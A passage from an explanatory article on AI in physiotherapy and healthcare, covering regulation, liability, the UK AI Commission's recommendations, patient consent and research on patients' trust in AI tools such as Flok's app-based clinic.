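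None of these jurisdictions has a blanket rule that a clinician must approve every AI result. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs without a clinician interpreting them. NHS Resolution regards AI as support for clinical judgement rather than a substitute for it "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", which could allow autonomous tools in Britain. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment. Under requirements that are being phased in, high-risk systems must be designed so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override or stop them.

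NHS Resolution warns that some AI tools may also come under British data protection rules on automated decision-making, which restrict important decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. A clinic whose app decides who can see a physiotherapist would need to check whether those rules apply.

If the program is a medical device, the trust should report the missed cancer to the MHRA, which can investigate and, if necessary, restrict the program or have it withdrawn. The MHRA doesn't compensate the injured man, and English courts rarely hold a regulator liable to an individual patient for failing to act sooner. Reporting is still important because the regulator may receive similar reports from ten trusts that have each seen only one missed tumour.

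### Telling patients and asking for consent

The Australian Physiotherapy Association requires clinicians to disclose whether AI is assisting in a patient's care. Patients must understand the AI's nature, purpose and limitations and agree to its use without pressure, and the clinician must document this. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy also wants informed consent before AI is used, particularly when a patient's data contributes to an AI model, and doesn't want that consent hidden in small print.

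NHS Resolution is more cautious, advising organisations to record consent "where required". Part of the difference is that consent can mean agreeing to an examination or treatment or, separately, to the use of personal data. NHS organisations may not need consent to use data in a patient's care, because they often have another legal basis for doing so, but they still have to tell patients how they use it. A signed data form doesn't show that the patient understood what part a program would play in the diagnosis.

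The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy wants patients to be able to decline AI-supported services where possible, without losing access to care. This is fairly easy when a physiotherapist uses a camera to measure a knee, because she can use a goniometer instead. It is much harder when an automated clinic offers same-day appointments and patients who decline must wait 18 weeks to see a physiotherapist. To follow the principle, a service would have to keep enough ordinary appointments for people who don't want to use the app.

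Failing to tell a patient that AI was used may be a professional breach without giving the patient a right to compensation. If nobody told the man that a program had assessed his notes, he would still have to show that knowing this would probably have changed what happened. Saying that he would have asked for a second opinion would help him only if the second clinician would probably have found the cancer in time.

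### The UK commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) to advise the British government, and the Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that commissioners already considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare.

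HTN describes the commission's answer as a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. Under this model, contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not bear all the responsibility once a tool is in use. The commission also wants stronger monitoring after a product goes on sale, closer attention to self-declared Class I products and fines for manufacturers that break the law. New tools could enter the health service in stages, starting with providers that have shown they are ready to use them safely.

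In the example, a clearer contract between the trust and the developer could settle in advance who pays if the developer failed to test the program on people with previous cancer. But such a contract doesn't usually give the man any rights, and it can't change the standard a disciplinary panel applies to the physiotherapist.

The commission recommends that the health department bring organisations together to make sure patients can get redress if their care falls below what they can reasonably expect. This could make claims easier for patients harmed by poor care. It would not obviously help the 10 patients in the earlier example, because their care met a reasonable standard.

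In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of the Medical Protection Society welcomes the commission's recognition that clinicians could become "liability sinks" and its view that they should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. But she is disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law.

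The government has agreed to all 44 recommendations, according to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (9 October 2026). Townley says that commitment doesn't extend to reforming product liability, so the definition of a product still depends on the Law Commission's review and on Parliament. For now, if the man's program was supplied as software alone, he would probably have to claim in negligence, most likely against the trust.

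## What patients trust and what they want to be told

When an app tells a woman with back pain to go to hospital, she may trust the app to recognise danger, the physiotherapist who recommended it or the health service that chose it, and she can trust one without trusting the others. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) surveyed US adults about trust in the health service, asking whether health systems would use AI responsibly and protect them from harm.

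What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. Someone who says in a survey that she trusts AI may still ignore its advice to go to an emergency department at night. Diagnosis depends on patients answering questions honestly, accepting referrals and coming back if they get worse, but research rarely measures these behaviors. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* found 12 studies of patients' views and experiences, most of them one-off surveys.

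### When more trust helps the patient

More trust is good for patients only if the advice is good enough. Suppose people with a serious disease ask a program whether they need a doctor. Those who trust it do what it advises, and those who don't trust it do the opposite. If s is the program's sensitivity and t is the share of people who trust it, then:

share who see a doctor = s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t)

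In the Beijing study of back pain, ChatGPT's sensitivity for serious disease was about 80% with a full questionnaire and 40% with only the patient's main complaint. At 80% sensitivity, if the share of patients who trust ChatGPT rose from half to nine-tenths, the number who see a doctor would rise from 50 to 74 of every 100 patients with serious disease. At 40%, the same rise in trust would reduce that number from 50 to 42, because more patients would believe a false reassurance.

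On these assumptions, trust starts to help once sensitivity passes 50%. Real patients are less consistent than this, and many who doubt a reassuring answer would wait anyway, so the threshold may be lower. The calculation also leaves out people without a serious disease, who lose time and sleep worse if they trust a false alarm.

### Patients who had used a tool

The most relevant interviews come from Norway, where Klevanger, Bones and colleagues spoke to 11 physiotherapy patients and 10 physiotherapists in 2021 during a trial of a program called SupportPrim PT (*Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, 2026). Patients filled in an online questionnaire before their first appointment, and the program turned their answers into a profile of things such as pain, sleep and mental distress. The physiotherapist then examined the patient and entered a diagnosis. The program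 advised only on treatment, by finding the three most similar earlier patients who had recovered well and showing how they had been treated.

Patients came to trust their physiotherapist's reasoning more, mainly because of the profile. Several said they would have revealed less without the questionnaire. But one man felt intimidated about facing the physiotherapist after sharing information about his mental health. A good questionnaire without AI might have had the same effects.

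Only two of the 11 patients had looked at the treatment suggestions with their physiotherapist, and six had not seen any of the program's screens. Physiotherapists tended to show patients only the suggestions that confirmed their own plan. One avoided opening the screen after the program had recommended stretching and passive treatment for a patient he was trying to persuade to exercise. Holding back poor advice is sensible, but a patient who sees the program only when its suggestions match the physiotherapist's plan will probably think both are more reliable than they are.

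The interviews can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers chose patients whose physiotherapists had already used the program with at least six other patients, and three of the four researchers had helped develop the program.

Stroke survivors found an AI rehabilitation system harder to use than caregivers did in *Stakeholder Perspectives and Perceived Usability of an AI‐Enabled Stroke Rehabilitation Platform* (Abi Saab, Mandigout and colleagues, 2026). The system, tested in Spain, Italy, France and Romania, sets exercises as games and adjusts their difficulty to the player. After 45 minutes of use, 27 stroke survivors gave it an average of 58.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, while 17 caregivers gave the same games 75.6. A service that asked only caregivers would have greatly overestimated how easy patients found the system to use.

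The patients doubted the system's reliability, which was consistent with their low confidence in using it. Patients, caregivers and professionals all wanted a clinician to supervise the exercises. But usability is not the same as trust, and these patients had used the system for less than an hour, watched by the people testing it.

### What Flok's patients said

Flok's early survey had a much more favourable result. NHS Lothian's *UK’s first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024) reports in a heading that 100% of patients rated AI physiotherapy "better" than or "the same as" human physiotherapy, but the text below specifies that these were patients who answered the survey. Of those, 57% rated it better. Future Care Capital later attributed the view to everyone in the pilot, which had more than 1,000 patients.

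NHS Lothian does not say how many people answered. If 200 of 1,000 patients did and 100% of them were satisfied, we still wouldn't know whether the other 800 were. The number of respondents can't be worked out from the percentages either. Seven would be enough to produce both the 57% and the 86% who said their symptoms had improved (four and six out of seven), although there were probably many more.

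The survey respondents are also unlikely to be typical. All the patients were NHS staff who had chosen to try the app. In Lothian, the app had already sent 5% of applicants elsewhere, and people who gave up after a session or two had less reason to fill in a survey about it. Respondents also had to compare the app with a human physiotherapist, though some may never have seen one for their back.

Even a complete survey of patient satisfaction would be a very poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. In the American military data, about 1.5% of people with back pain had a serious disease. If an app missed all of them, and they were all unhappy with it, about 98.5% of its patients could still be satisfied. Some of the missed patients might be satisfied too, at least at first, because the app had offered them a same-day appointment and a reassuring explanation.

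Ratings were lower in the larger Cambridgeshire pilot. *AI-powered physiotherapy clinic given thumbs-up by MSK patients* (McMillan, 2025) reports that 78% of patients rated their experience as good or very good, and 80% rated it as equivalent to or better than face-to-face physiotherapy. Clinicians had referred some of these patients, so the group may have been less enthusiastic from the start than the NHS volunteers. One patient, a primary school teacher, was disappointed not to get a face-to-face appointment but was pleased with the results, and said that without the app she might still have been waiting. For many patients, the realistic alternative was several months without any physiotherapy, which makes favourable ratings more likely.

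The name given to software may also affect patients' trust. Media coverage called Flok's software an "AI physiotherapist". British law protects the title "physiotherapist", and Cowman asked the Health and Care Professions Council about this use of it. A patient who knows that physiotherapists are registered professionals could reasonably, but wrongly, assume that the software had met the same requirements.

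### Patients asked to imagine a tool

Surveys about imagined tools reach more people, but the answers depend heavily on the use described. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a survey of 300 patients at orthopaedic clinics, 55.2% were receptive to AI that helps to diagnose from images, but only 34.7% were comfortable with chatbots. Seven in ten feared that AI would erode their relationship with the surgeon. Many physiotherapy patients have the same kinds of complaint, so these findings probably apply to them fairly well.

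In an audiology survey, *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and ‘Glue Ear’ Diagnosis*, Bennett, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described a five-year-old with hearing difficulties whose test results led an AI system to suggest an 85% likelihood of glue ear (fluid behind the eardrum). Of the respondents, 87.2% would trust such a system at least a little, but only 12.8% would trust it a great deal. Most respondents were clinicians and only 25 were patients or carers, though the two groups had similar views overall. The clinicians worried more about inaccurate predictions and about whether AI was flexible enough to suit every patient. The description didn't make clear who would be responsible for the final diagnosis, so some people may have trusted the system because they assumed an audiologist would check it.

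Larger surveys come from general medicine. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. In *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a Polish survey, 40.7% were unsure whether they would trust an AI diagnosis even with a doctor involved, and only 5.9% would trust it fully.

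General surveys like these are a poor guide to what patients think at a particular physiotherapy clinic. Someone who is unsure about AI in the abstract may not object to a camera that measures her knee while the physiotherapist stands beside her.

### The same advice with a different label

Experiments can show how much mentioning AI matters, because researchers can keep everything else the same. I know of none with physiotherapy patients.

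 The main ones come from general medicine and use written advice or descriptions of doctors.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human using AI. They found it equally easy to understand under all three labels, but rated it as more reliable and more empathic when they believed that a human alone had written it. Advice labelled "human + AI" did no better than advice labelled "AI". The label's effect was small. A reliability rating picked at random from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

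*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the doctor's description mentioned AI. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned to 3.16 for a doctor who used it for diagnosis, and to 3.32 for one who used it only for administration. Since administrative use also lowered willingness, people seem to have been reacting partly to the word "AI" and not just to the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

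In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, by contrast, most patients said they would not think differently of their own heart doctor for using AI, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology. The results probably differ partly because the focus groups were discussing doctors they knew, some of them for years, whereas the people in the experiments were judging strangers. People may also be unaware of how a label affects them, in which case only an experiment would detect the effect.

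Physiotherapists usually see patients several times and examine them by hand, so the label probably matters less to these patients than to people reading advice online. It may matter more at a first appointment, when the patient doesn't know the physiotherapist yet.

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) varied how the doctor used the AI. In two German experiments, 489 and 570 people imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in pictures of the retina, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment varied whether the doctor assessed the pictures before seeing the AI's output.

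The table shows trust in the doctor's decisions in the second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published statistical model.

| What the AI did | Doctor saw the pictures and AI output together | Doctor assessed the pictures first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Also suggested a diagnosis | 4.9 | 5.4 |

A diagnosis suggested by AI clearly lowered trust only when the doctor had not first formed an independent view. In written comments, many people worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and some themselves proposed that the doctor should judge first. This is reasonable, although clinicians who judge first can still be misled by wrong advice.

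Lower trust did not always make people less willing to follow the doctor's advice. The first experiment found no significant difference, but in the second, people were less willing when the AI had suggested a diagnosis. Nobody had to act on the advice in either experiment. The participants' average age was about 25, well below that of most people who need eye care, but the setting is close to an optometrist's work.

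### What to tell a patient

Patients say they want to know when AI is involved. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients in a US health system that serves many people with little money or insurance. Of these patients, 92% emphasised transparency and 82% emphasised oversight by a clinician. Fewer than half knew that AI was already being used to support medical decisions.

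The experiments suggest that mentioning AI lowers patients' trust. Saying nothing might preserve that trust, but the patient would then be mistaken about how the clinician made the decision, and in many places the clinician would also breach a professional duty. It is better to explain how she used the tool. If she examined the patient's knee before looking at the software's result, for example, she can say so.

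The people Bennett and colleagues surveyed most often wanted to know how accurate the system is, how it works and what its risks are. A single accuracy figure may mislead them. Suppose the footballer's MRI program finds no tear. If the physiotherapist told her only that the program detects 94% of tears, the ligament would sound safe. She needs to know that one in four patients like her would still have a tear despite this result. The physiotherapist can then explain why she wants a radiologist to look at the scan.

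Telling patients once how AI was used may not be enough. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 15% of respondents in the first experiment and 22% in the second because they could not correctly report how the doctor had used the AI, although they had just read about it four times. Patients who are in pain or worried will probably take in less. The physiotherapist could ask the footballer to explain in her own words what the software did and what happens next.

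### Patients who bring a chatbot's diagnosis

Sometimes patients consult AI themselves. *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* cites an early survey in which 78.4% of 607 people were willing to use ChatGPT for self-diagnosis, though this figure doesn't show how many actually did. In *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists* (Deodato, Sabot and colleagues, 2025), the physiotherapists surveyed rated self-diagnosis by chatbot as a significant risk.

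Nguyen, in *The ghost in the consultation room*, advises physiotherapists to go through a chatbot's plan with the patient and explain what needs to change, rather than dismiss it. In his example, a chatbot recommends a sensible strengthening programme to Sarah, a 34-year-old office worker with back pain, based on her scan. The programme doesn't suit her because she is afraid of ending up disabled like her father and can't manage more than ten minutes of exercise before a work deadline. Nguyen also worries that chatbots treat every finding in a scan report as damage that needs repair, which may frighten patients and make their pain worse.

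He founded an AI company, and his article is an opinion piece with no data on how often any of this happens. Sarah could also have told the chatbot about her father and her deadline, and a good chatbot might have asked. But his advice to examine the plan together is sound, and it works for a diagnosis too.

Suppose a 50-year-old man uploads his MRI report to a chatbot, which answers that a bulging disc is causing his back pain. The physiotherapist can first ask to see both what he typed and the answer, because a missing symptom or a leading question may explain the diagnosis. She can also ask what worries him most about it. Then she can treat the diagnosis as a hypothesis and tell him what signs to expect if it is right, such as pain or numbness in the part of the leg that the affected nerve supplies, so they can check for them together during the examination. If the signs are absent, she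 can explain that about 60% of pain-free people his age have a bulging disc.

The chatbot's answer is based on his report and his account of the symptoms, both of which she already has, so she shouldn't count it as a second opinion in favour of the diagnosis. The conversation may still have produced new evidence. If the chatbot asked about his bladder and he remembered a change he hadn't thought worth mentioning, she should give that symptom full weight.

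Nguyen suggests opening with "This is a really solid starting point", but that would be a mistake if the plan were unsafe. Starting with criticism of the chatbot would be just as wrong if it had told someone with new numbness between the legs to go to hospital. The physiotherapist should check for the symptoms immediately and, if the patient does have them, arrange the emergency referral.

### People who can't or don't want to use an app

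Most studies of patients' views leave out the people who would find the technology hardest to use. Abi Saab and colleagues excluded anyone who could not use the games during the test, as well as people with severe problems with thinking, communication or sight. The remaining participants described a lack of digital skills as a major barrier, but this lack was not linked to their usability scores. This may be because the people with the greatest difficulty had been excluded.

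In the Polish survey, more than 42% of patients thought they lacked the skills to use AI, and more than 86% thought support from medical staff was important. The need for help rose with age. Older people are also among the most likely to need physiotherapy. *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Using Digital Health Platforms* cites a figure that more than half of British adults aged 75 or over have sought treatment for osteoarthritis.

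Health Tech World's *England’s first AI-run NHS physio clinic halves back pain waiting list* (2025) reports that the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy is concerned about patients who can't or don't want to use an app. Flok's clinic has since expanded to 11 NHS areas, where it is available to more than 2.4 million patients. McMillan (2026), in *Thousands more people receive faster access to expert support*, reports that the clinic sees more patients from deprived backgrounds, on average, than face-to-face services in the same areas. This is plausible, because someone who would lose pay by attending a clinic can use an app in the evening. But the article gives no figures, and an app could reach more people on low incomes while excluding people who are over 80, have poor sight or speak little English. To find out whether it does, the NHS would need to record who was offered the app, who declined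 and who started but could not continue.

Some patients who can use an app well still prefer to see a person. In Cambridgeshire, fewer than 2% of the 2,500 patients asked for or needed a referral to a face-to-face service, but this figure may understate how many wanted one. It leaves out people who refused the app at the start, and those who stopped using it may not have asked for anything else. Patients may also have feared a long wait if they asked to see a physiotherapist. A fairer test of preference would offer both options with the same waiting time and count how many people choose each.
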